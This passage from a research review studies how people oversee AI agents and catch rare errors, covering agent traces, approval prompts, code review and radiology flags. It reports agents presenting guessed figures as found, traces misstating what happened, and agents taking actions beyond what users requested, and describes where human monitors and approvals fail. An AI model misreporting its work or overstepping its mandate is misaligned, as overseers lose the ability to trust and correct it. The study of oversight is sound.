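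*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with this trace and with other ways of presenting it. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

### A sensible process with a wrong number in it

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once and supervised its work. They could change its plans or take over the browser. The hardest job was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

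The most common problem was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. This happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

The agent's plan is easy to accept because a careful person would also look up the ticket prices, multiply by four, look up the price of the passes, and subtract. A summary of those steps can look the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. If the guess is $10 too high and one child needs a youth ticket, the calculated saving is $40 too high, even though the plan is sensible and the arithmetic is correct.

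The agent made other choices that affected the answer. It assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which only two participants noticed. Ticket prices also varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted to use a different price: the average, the highest or the weekend price. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter rule would have counted more errors.

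The trace can also be wrong about what happened. In another task, it listed three items in an online shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed it.

### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and the second was a written justification of the answer with links to screenshots. The third listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants judged finished results and could always open the full trace.

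| Summary | Wrong results recognised | Correct results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, so the differences could be due to chance. Each format had its own set of tasks, so the wrong results shown with the list may have been easier to recognise. People also spent the most time with the list.

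When participants accepted a wrong result, they most often said that the process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart of actions encourages that judgment, whereas the graphs that helped students check maths solutions showed where each number came from. A list of assumptions can show explicitly that the agent estimated the youth price. But some participants felt lost without the order of events, and people opened the full trace more often with the list than with either of the other summaries.

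In the third study, the researchers linked a list of requirements and assumptions to highlighted passages and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new people each judged four results with this display and four with the original trace. Half of the results were wrong. Accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%, and the published averages make it possible to work out where the difference came from:

| | Original trace | New display |
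|---|---|---|
| Wrong results recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct result (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong result (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. Accuracy improved only because there were two fewer false alarms, but people who recognised an error did so about 40 seconds faster.

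The change in confidence matters more. With the original trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a correct one, so a company could have asked a second person to check low-confidence approvals. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so that safeguard would have stopped working.

The ticks may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace contained a claim that the agent had met it, even if the claim was false. But each of the two confidence scores for wrong results is based on only 11 judgments, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the two displays in how many errors people catch.

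### How developers check agents at work

Working developers also judge an agent by whether its plan looks right. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about how they oversaw their agents. The developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, worked out a plan with the agent, sometimes watched it run, and reviewed the result. Most never deliberately followed the agent's reasoning while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

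Reviewing the result took a lot of effort. To save time, developers skimmed the output, trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects, assumed that it had followed its plan, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One had released a feature in a programming language that they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if the answers were similar. Agreement is useful evidence only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

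How carefully developers reviewed code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line for serious projects, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Developers felt they had to review all the code again after asking an agent to fix a fault, because it might have changed something else.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly. Their habits may not be typical, especially for longer jobs.

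### Errors that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when code passes its tests but is still wrong. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning an error that the visible checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

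The researchers had results for 71 tasks with a silent defect, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. Showing them their results after the first three tasks did not noticeably change how confident they were in the next three.

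One task was to add up gym members' charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this. A better test is to enter a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far people got in all 71 tasks:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
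| A check aimed at a specific risk in the task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 |
| A successful fix | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The biggest drop came between the first two stages, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. An activity log would have shown extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks. In five tasks, people had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognise it, so more evidence alone would not have been enough.

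The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the defect that ignored refunds, but one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no noticeable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time is a result of finding the defect, because someone who finds one then has to correct the code and test it again. The difference therefore does not show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the rest.

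The researchers also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. This is consistent with caution that fades as soon as the agent gets something right.

The evidence for such a quick decline is weak. All 11 tasks came from only six people, and one success in 11 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 41%. If participants had fixed one more of those defects, the difference in fix rates would not have been significant in a simple test. The tasks also differed between the two groups, although the difference in fix rates remained significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants fixed roughly 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure in a round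 of three tasks. That comparison is also imperfect, because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

People fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often targeted the right problem. Practice or seeing their earlier results could explain the improvement. Four of every six tasks began with faulty code, so participants had far more reason to expect errors than someone whose agent is nearly always right.

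### What approval rates cannot show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%.

A high approval rate does not show that reviewers are careless. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only those 20 and approve 99.8% of the requests. Reviewers who approve 97% reject 300 requests, which could include all of the dangerous ones or none. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the company may have changed which actions require a prompt.

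The much higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them more carefully, but it could also be because each plan contains many steps. If users object to 3% of individual steps, and the objections are independent, they will object to at least one step in about 39% of 16-step plans. They may also reject a workable plan because they prefer a different approach.

Approval rates also leave out actions that never produce a prompt. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people sometimes approve actions out of fatigue. If so, a system that learns from past approvals could learn to allow actions the user never properly considered.

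To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work with an AI agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That is far below the catch rates in the trace studies, where half or more of the results were wrong. The low-prevalence effect could explain some of the gap. But the testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. They had to judge a single command among many prompts, whereas participants in the trace studies knew their only job was to decide whether a result was correct.

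The decline during a session is hard to interpret. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. It also does not report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so it is unclear whether they became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones or less willing to reject any command. The company also had an interest in the result, because it was defending its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check.

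A smaller experiment also found that people approve actions they probably should not. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved actions one by one, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote general rules in advance. The rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than either of the other two methods. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, participants had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

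An approval prompt can leave out the information a user needs to make a sound decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, notes that prompts usually show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Looking at the command for longer would not help the user, because the dangerous code is in a file that the prompt does not show. Of the study's 290 reports, 31 involved prompts that gave users too little information, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

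Wu and colleagues found some evidence that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without a close look. General carefulness may explain part of this difference but not all of it, because developers who said they reviewed most or all of the agent's code carefully were not significantly better at scrutinising its actions than other developers.

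Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how heavily developers used agents, which might have explained it because frequent users hear about more problems and face more prompts.

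### The order and size of code changes

Developers who review an agent's code often have to read changes to several files. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Popular review tools list the files alphabetically, so a reviewer may read a file first or last because of its name.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether file order matters by asking 106 people to review a change to five short files of Java code. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. One defect denied some customers a discount, and the other overcharged British customers for shipping. Participants did not know that the code had planted defects.

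| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 61% (34 of 56) | 36% (18 of 50) |
| Wrong shipping charge | 52% (26 of 50) | 43% (24 of 56) |

The difference for the shipping defect could easily be due to chance, but that is less likely for the discount defect. People also kept the first file on screen longer, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last. About three-quarters of them thought file position had not affected whether they found the defects.

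Finding one defect did not make people less likely to find the other, unlike in the experiment with faces hidden in forests. Participants may have kept looking after finding one defect because reviewers normally check every file in a code review.

Records from real projects fit the experiment, but they are weaker evidence. Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 proposed code changes and found that later files received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied 330,343 changes and found that 56.7% of files in first position were later part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth.

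Some of that difference may come from the size of the change, since only changes with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file. Alphabetical order also isn't random, because related files often have similar names. A later bug fix is only a rough sign that reviewers missed an error, since more than half of all first files had one and the reviewers may have had no way to foresee the problem.

The risk of a later bug fix was lowest for changes with about ten files and higher for smaller and larger ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Each additional file in a change reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, but this does not show that the comments were useless. Reviewers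 may comment most on difficult files, which are also the most likely to contain bugs.

Changing the order of the files may help reviewers. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a test in which 29 expert reviewers made 23% more comments when software arranged the files by similarity instead of alphabetically. They also identified somewhat more of the files that needed attention, which is more useful evidence than the number of comments but still doesn't show how many errors they caught.

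File order may matter even more with agents, because developers often review the code again after each correction. A developer who starts at the top every time could read the first file carefully several times and never give the last one the same attention. Starting with a different file each time might help, though reversing the second reader's order made no detectable difference in English breast screening.

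## Studies of automatic flags that point to suspected errors

Reviewers who can't check everything closely may want software that flags where to look. Radiologists have such software, called computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious places in an image but leaves the radiologist to decide what to report. The marks may appear during the radiologist's first look. Other designs label the whole image, for example as "Cancer Present", or compare the image with the radiologist's finished report and flag it for a second look only if the two disagree.

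Flags can lead people to catch more of the flagged errors and fewer of the rest. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the absence of a flag is also evidence. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, and the software flags two-thirds of the wrong ones and one-third of the correct ones. A flagged output then has an 18% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one has a 5% chance. For an ideal reviewer with a $d'$ of 2 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, the ideal-criterion formula gives:

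| | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 54% | 1.8% |
| With software, flagged outputs | 40% | 4.0% |
| With software, unflagged outputs | 67% | 0.7% |
| With software, all outputs | 49% | 1.8% |

With the software, this reviewer misses more of the unflagged errors but fewer errors in total. A study meant to show that flags do harm therefore has to compare the total misses and false alarms of reviewers with and without the software. The calculation assumes that unflagged errors are no harder to see than flagged ones. The flags help less if the software and the reviewer tend to overlook the same errors.

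### Marks on the image

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) trained students to look for cancers that she had pasted into mammograms. Each session had 1,000 images, 100 of them with a cancer. Of those 100, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

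In one experiment, 20 students saw the boxes from the start in one session. In the other, they answered once before seeing the boxes and again afterward.

| | Boxes from the start | Boxes after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, all cancers | 29% | 21% |
| Missed, correctly boxed cancers | 6% | 11% |

These averages imply that when the box was missing or misplaced, students missed at least 40% of cancers if boxes were shown from the start and at least 26% if they were shown afterwards. False alarms did not differ significantly.

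The evidence for Kunar's recommendation to show marks after the first look is weaker than it seems. The whole advantage came from images with a misplaced box. For cancers with no box, the timing of the marks made no significant difference. Students answered only "present" or "absent", so someone who believed a misplaced box got credit for a cancer they had never seen. Students also spent only about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first, so they probably did not search again.

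Making the boxes optional did not work well either. In a separate experiment, students requested the boxes on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically. However, their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% compared with 30%.

Neither experiment included a session without the software. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that did. When the software failed to mark a cancer, people using it were more likely to miss that cancer than people working without it. Kunar and Watson also tested warnings that the software's boxes could be wrong. When half of the images contained a mass, a strong warning reduced false alarms and led people to miss fewer masses outside a misplaced box. When 10% of the images contained a mass, the same kind of warning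 reduced only false alarms.

*Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that marks did help radiologists. Six radiologists read liver scans from 277 patients with colorectal cancer, looking for metastases (tumours that have spread from the original cancer). The scans showed 324 metastases among many harmless lesions, mostly cysts. Each radiologist read the scans in four sessions, with or without marks, and with instructions to report either every lesion or only suspected metastases.

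| Instruction | Marks | Metastases caught | False alarms | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report suspected metastases | No | 62.5% | 10.2% | 18 s |
| Report suspected metastases | Yes | 66.8% | 10.4% | 17 s |
| Report every lesion | No | 68.0% | 17.2% | 38 s |
| Report every lesion | Yes | 67.8% | 16.1% | 30 s |

Yoon and colleagues think the marks counteracted satisfaction of search by pointing to further metastases after the radiologist had found an obvious one. Consistent with this, the marks raised the share of metastases caught by 4.3 percentage points, but the share of affected patients in whom the radiologist found at least one by only 2.2 points. Many of the extra finds were probably second or later metastases in the same patient, but this is an inference, because the study did not directly compare first and later finds. The software's maker paid for the study and employs one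 of its authors.

Radiologists caught about as many metastases when asked to report every lesion as when shown the software's marks, but they took twice as long and raised more false alarms. The software alone found 91% of metastases at least 10 mm across and 46% of those between 5 and 9 mm, so a missing mark was much weaker evidence against a small tumour than against a large one. The totals in the table combine marked and unmarked metastases, so the marks could have made radiologists miss more of the small ones even though the overall result improved.

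### The wording of the machine's verdict

A verdict beside the image avoids covering any tissue with a mark, but people may still rely on it too much. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested four versions of such a verdict on 152 people without medical training. Everyone searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, the same rates as in the example of the ideal reviewer. Each group saw one set of messages:

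| Group | Message on flagged images | Message on other images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People who saw "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers, even though the message was wrong 82% of the time. False alarms did not differ significantly between the groups, which on average reported a cancer in 15.5% to 16.9% of images. The choice of messages had a modest effect on misses, accounting for about 6% of the variation in people's miss rates.

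People were generally more likely to miss a cancer when the software had failed to flag it, and the effect was larger when every image carried a message. Being told that no cancer was present seems to have led people to miss more cancers than seeing no message did. The same may be true of AI review tools that label every clean result "no problems found". Ticks beside an agent's completed requirements may have given people false confidence in a similar way.

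The comparison between "present" and "likely" is less convincing. Group 2 missed more of the cancers that the software had flagged than of those it had not, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. The study also had no group without software, so it shows which message worked best but not whether any of them was better than using no software.

### Separating prevalence from the effect of AI

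Cancer prevalence can hide the effect of AI support, because radiologists who test a new system usually see far more cancers than they would at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) helps separate the two effects. The study used 758 mammograms from ordinary screening at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the rereading, with two reading each case and discussion of any case that either had flagged. Six weeks later, they repeated the process with an AI system that scored each examination and marked suspicious areas.

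The values of $d'$ and $c$ here come from applying the signal detection formulas to the final decisions:

| | Cancers caught | False alarms | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The first two rows show what happened when cancers became common and there was no AI. Radiologists caught more cancers but raised many more false alarms, as expected if they required less evidence. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did not tell the radiologists how many cases were cancers, but think they gradually realised there were many. Besides the difference in prevalence, the original radiologists were dealing with real patients and knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, while the study radiologists had no such information. That probably explains part of the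 fall in $d'$, which a change in criterion alone would not produce.

The last two rows give a better estimate of the effect of AI, because the radiologists, images and prevalence were the same in both. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also raised 71 fewer false alarms, or about three fewer for each additional cancer missed. They seem to have become better at distinguishing cases with cancer from cases without it, but they also became less willing to raise an alarm. However, the session with AI always came second, so practice or memory may have contributed to these changes.

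The AI mostly led radiologists to drop their own suspicions. Individual readers changed an assessment from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive 6 times. Of the 168 dropped suspicions, 57 concerned women who had cancer. The radiologists had already reported something suspicious without the AI, so these were not search errors. They were more likely to drop a suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than when they saw microcalcifications.

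This effect might reverse in ordinary screening. The AI's threshold for flagging a case matched that of radiologists who see few cancers, so it was stricter than that of radiologists who were seeing a cancer in every second case. On its own, the AI flagged 69% of the cancers, more than the original screening had caught. Radiologists who have become very strict because cancers are rare might therefore catch more with the AI's help, but this study can't show whether they would.

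### A second look where person and machine disagree

Software that runs only after the radiologist has signed the report cannot distract them during the first reading. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested such software at two Dutch hospitals. The software analysed 25,104 chest X-rays, extracted the findings from the radiologists' written reports, and looked for anything in the image that the report did not mention.

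| Stage | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Examined by the software | 25,104 |
| Image and report disagreed | 5,289 |
| Outside radiologist judged that the report missed something important | 47 |
| Hospital's own radiologist agreed | 35 |

Most of the 35 confirmed misses were lung nodules, and six were small collapsed areas of lung. The outside radiologist, who worked for the software company, took less than five hours to review all the disagreements, or under nine minutes per confirmed miss. That is little time to spend if even a few of the nodules were early cancers.

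But the outside radiologist was still searching for rare targets. Only about 0.7% of the disagreements led to a confirmed miss, roughly five times the rate of 0.14% among all the X-rays. The outside radiologist spent an average of three seconds on each case, and nobody rechecked the 5,242 cases that this person dismissed, so there is no way to know how many important findings the second look missed. Findings that both the original radiologist and the software had overlooked did not get a second look.

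The hospitals' radiologists had written their reports before the test, so they could not have relied on the software to catch their mistakes. Radiologists who know the software will check their work might search less carefully. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study in which people examined less of an image on their first look when they expected marks to follow.

### Doubtful passages in AI-written text

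Software can also mark passages of AI text that are likely to be wrong. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a system that scores short passages, or spans, by how uncertain a language model is about them. Five people checked 2,000 spans from the answers of a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, against outside sources. Of the 291 spans with high uncertainty, 77.7% were factually wrong. The system and the human checkers agreed on 89.4% of all spans, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

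| | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as uncertain | 226 | 65 |
| Not marked | 147 | 1,562 |

A reader who checked only the marked spans would find 61% of the errors by checking about 15% of the text's spans, but about one in twelve of the unmarked spans would still be wrong. Uncertainty marks are least useful for mistakes the model makes confidently.

In *U-Lens* (2026), people reading without marks became suspicious of exact dates, numbers, names and titles, and of anything that conflicted with what they already knew. Marks could make readers less suspicious of such details if they assume, for example, that an unmarked date is correct. Neither study tested whether this happens.

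In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested highlights that mark suspected errors for professional translators. In the main task, 24 translators corrected machine translations into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, a separate model trained to detect errors, or changes made by other translators. None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, and those based on human corrections differed only modestly from the automatic ones. The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations. All three kinds of highlight marked most of these errors, so the planted errors provide little evidence about what translators do when a serious error is left unmarked.

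Showing reviewers evidence may be safer than showing them a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini, with the help of an AI fact-checker that searched the web. They compared ten groups on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. Without help, people were right about 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged wrongly. With search results and quotations but no verdict, they were right about 79.3% and 64.0%, and only the first increase was statistically significant. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but people did significantly worse than without help when it was wrong.

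In a later round, when people from the same pool had become better at the task, evidence alone no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate overall. In a different set of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right but did not change it significantly when the AI was wrong. Even showing an alternative answer may therefore do little to expose the AI's mistakes.

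Jain and colleagues also used the fact-checker's uncertainty to decide which sentences people should check. The fact-checker alone correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the 280 least certain sentences were sent to several people, with evidence, and the majority's answer was used. But the published rates imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, and that about 125 of them were in sentences nobody checked, so people had no chance to correct them.

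### AI reviews of code

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) provides the clearest evidence that people miss more unflagged errors in AI-assisted text or code. Twenty-nine professional developers reviewed small programs with planted problems. They worked alone, started from a review written by GPT-4, or started from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete reviews but told the developers that an AI had written them.

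| Starting point | Planted problems in the final review (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 42 min |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 min |
| Complete review | 100% | 57 min |

GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average, but developers who started from these reviews found no more of the problems than developers who started without one. If they kept every problem GPT-4 had listed, they found only about 14% of those it had missed (8 of every 58). This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median. But unless developers working alone would have found nearly all the problems GPT-4 listed, those with its review must have missed more of the other problems than those working alone.

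The developers' comments suggest an explanation, because those with GPT-4's review mostly commented on lines it had already mentioned. Together they covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working alone. A company that asks several people to review the same code may benefit less if they all start from the same AI review.

The study has only 24 reviews for each starting point, so it could have missed a modest improvement in the total. GPT-4 is also much weaker than current models, and a reviewer misses fewer errors by following an AI review that names nearly all of them. But the few errors left for the person to find are likely to be the least obvious ones. The complete reviews show that developers will keep correct comments, but not how well they would find one remaining error after an AI had correctly named all the others.

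Flags also take time to check. Neither kind of review saved developers time, and GPT-4's reviews mainly added minor problems to the final list. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many of the automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones. The changes also took longer on average to close.

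## Tests of remedies for missing rare errors

Automatic flags change what is on the reviewer's screen. Other remedies instead change the items reviewers practise on, what they earn for catching an error, or how many people look at each item. Many of these remedies reduce misses, but often only because reviewers become more willing to report an error, which also increases false alarms.

That can still be a good trade. If a remedy raises the catch rate by $\Delta C$ and the false alarm rate by $\Delta F$, at prevalence $p$, it does more good than harm when

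$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\Delta F}{\Delta C}$$

Suppose a remedy adds 20 percentage points to the catch rate and 5 to the false alarm rate. At 20% prevalence, the remedy is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, a miss has to do about 25 times as much harm as a false alarm.

### When a majority vote makes things worse

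Asking several people and going with the majority is an obvious remedy that can backfire. Gunnar Epping and five colleagues show how in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They reanalysed experiments in which students judged whether single white blood cells were blasts, which in this task meant cancerous cells. The students knew how common blasts were but got no feedback during the main part of the experiment. When 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed an average of 51.1% of the blasts.

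Suppose that each voter catches a blast with probability $q$, independently of the others. A majority of three catches it if all three say yes or exactly two do, which has probability

$$q^3+3q^2(1-q)$$

If $q$ is below one half, this is smaller than $q$, so three people do worse than one. The same reasoning for seven voters gives the last column:

| Each person misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of seven misses |
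|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |

The students' votes followed this pattern. At 10% prevalence, the miss rate rose as Epping and colleagues increased the number of votes from one to seven, whereas extra votes reduced errors in almost every other condition.

Majority voting can fail to catch more errors even when the average reviewer catches most of them, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of the easier half of errors and 70% of the harder half, or 45% overall. A majority vote of seven reviewers would miss 3% of the easier errors and 87% of the harder ones, which is still 45% overall, so the company would pay for seven reviews and catch no more errors than with one.

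A company could instead flag an output whenever any of the seven reviewers objects. If each reviewer independently missed 51.1% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of good outputs, the group would miss only 1% of errors but would flag 30% of good outputs. The number of votes required is therefore a criterion too, and a company can change it without retraining anybody.

### Feedback items and recalibration

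Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants again judged blood cells. About two-thirds of the images represented the real work, and 20% of these were blasts in every group. The remaining third had known answers, and only these images came with feedback and counted towards the prizes.

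The researchers varied the share of feedback items that were blasts (20% or 50%) and the response format. Some participants answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

When 20% of the feedback items were blasts, individuals missed 35 to 40% of the blasts in the real work and wrongly reported 10 to 15% of the other cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which made the two error rates much more equal. Participants seem to have adopted a looser criterion for reporting a blast. However, the change in feedback also raised the share of blasts among all the images a participant saw from 20% to 30%, so the feedback itself may not explain the whole effect.

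Giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers made little difference to individuals' error rates, but it helped when the researchers combined nine people's answers. Someone who thinks a cell is 45% likely to be a blast and someone who thinks it is 2% likely would both vote no, so counting votes loses a difference that averaging probabilities keeps.

The probabilities could still be too low across the board. Recalibration corrects this by using the items with known answers. It turns a probability $r$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, which are zero at 50% and negative below it, then stretches them by $\alpha$ and shifts them by $\beta$:

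$$\ln\frac{f(r)}{1-f(r)}=\alpha\ln\frac{r}{1-r}+\beta$$

The researchers chose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fitted the known answers. If $\alpha$ were 2 and $\beta$ were 2.2 (invented values), an average of 35% would become 72%, an average of 10% would stay at 10%, and any image with an average above 25% would count as a blast.

They recalibrated each person's answers first, and then the average of nine people's recalibrated answers. With 20% feedback items, the results were roughly as follows:

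| Labels from nine people | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| Probabilities, each person recalibrated | 55% |
| Probabilities, each person and then the group recalibrated | 9% |

Recalibrating each person separately did harm. A participant who labelled the minimum of 200 images had seen only about 13 blasts with feedback, which is very little to base a correction on. The group's averages were then much too low. Roughly 75% of the images with an average between about 29% and 43% were blasts. Correcting the averages moved many of these images above 50%, and the false alarm rate was still only about 3%.

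Recalibrating the group cannot improve sensitivity. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, the formula keeps the images in the same order, so recalibrating has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for calling an image a blast. The group was more sensitive than a typical individual because it pooled nine people's judgments. The signal detection formulas give a $d'$ of 3.2 for missing 9% of blasts with 3% false alarms, compared with about 1.5 for the individual. The yes-or-no groups may have been just as sensitive, since missing 28% with 0.4% false alarms gives the same $d'$.

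The lower cut-off was worthwhile here. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, lowering the miss rate from 28% to 9% catches 38 more blasts and adds at most 24 false alarms. If only 1% of the images were blasts and the rates stayed the same, the lower cut-off would catch about two more blasts and add up to 30 false alarms.

Image classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, so much of the labellers' reluctance to say yes had carried over to the classifiers.

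This experiment involved AI training data, but the participants labelled cells rather than checking an AI's work. To use recalibration on AI output, a company would have to ask reviewers how likely the output is to contain an error, instead of giving them an approve button. Few companies will pay nine people to answer that question for every draft. A single reviewer's answers can be recalibrated, but the experiment suggests that this requires far more than 13 known errors.

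### Bursts of frequent targets

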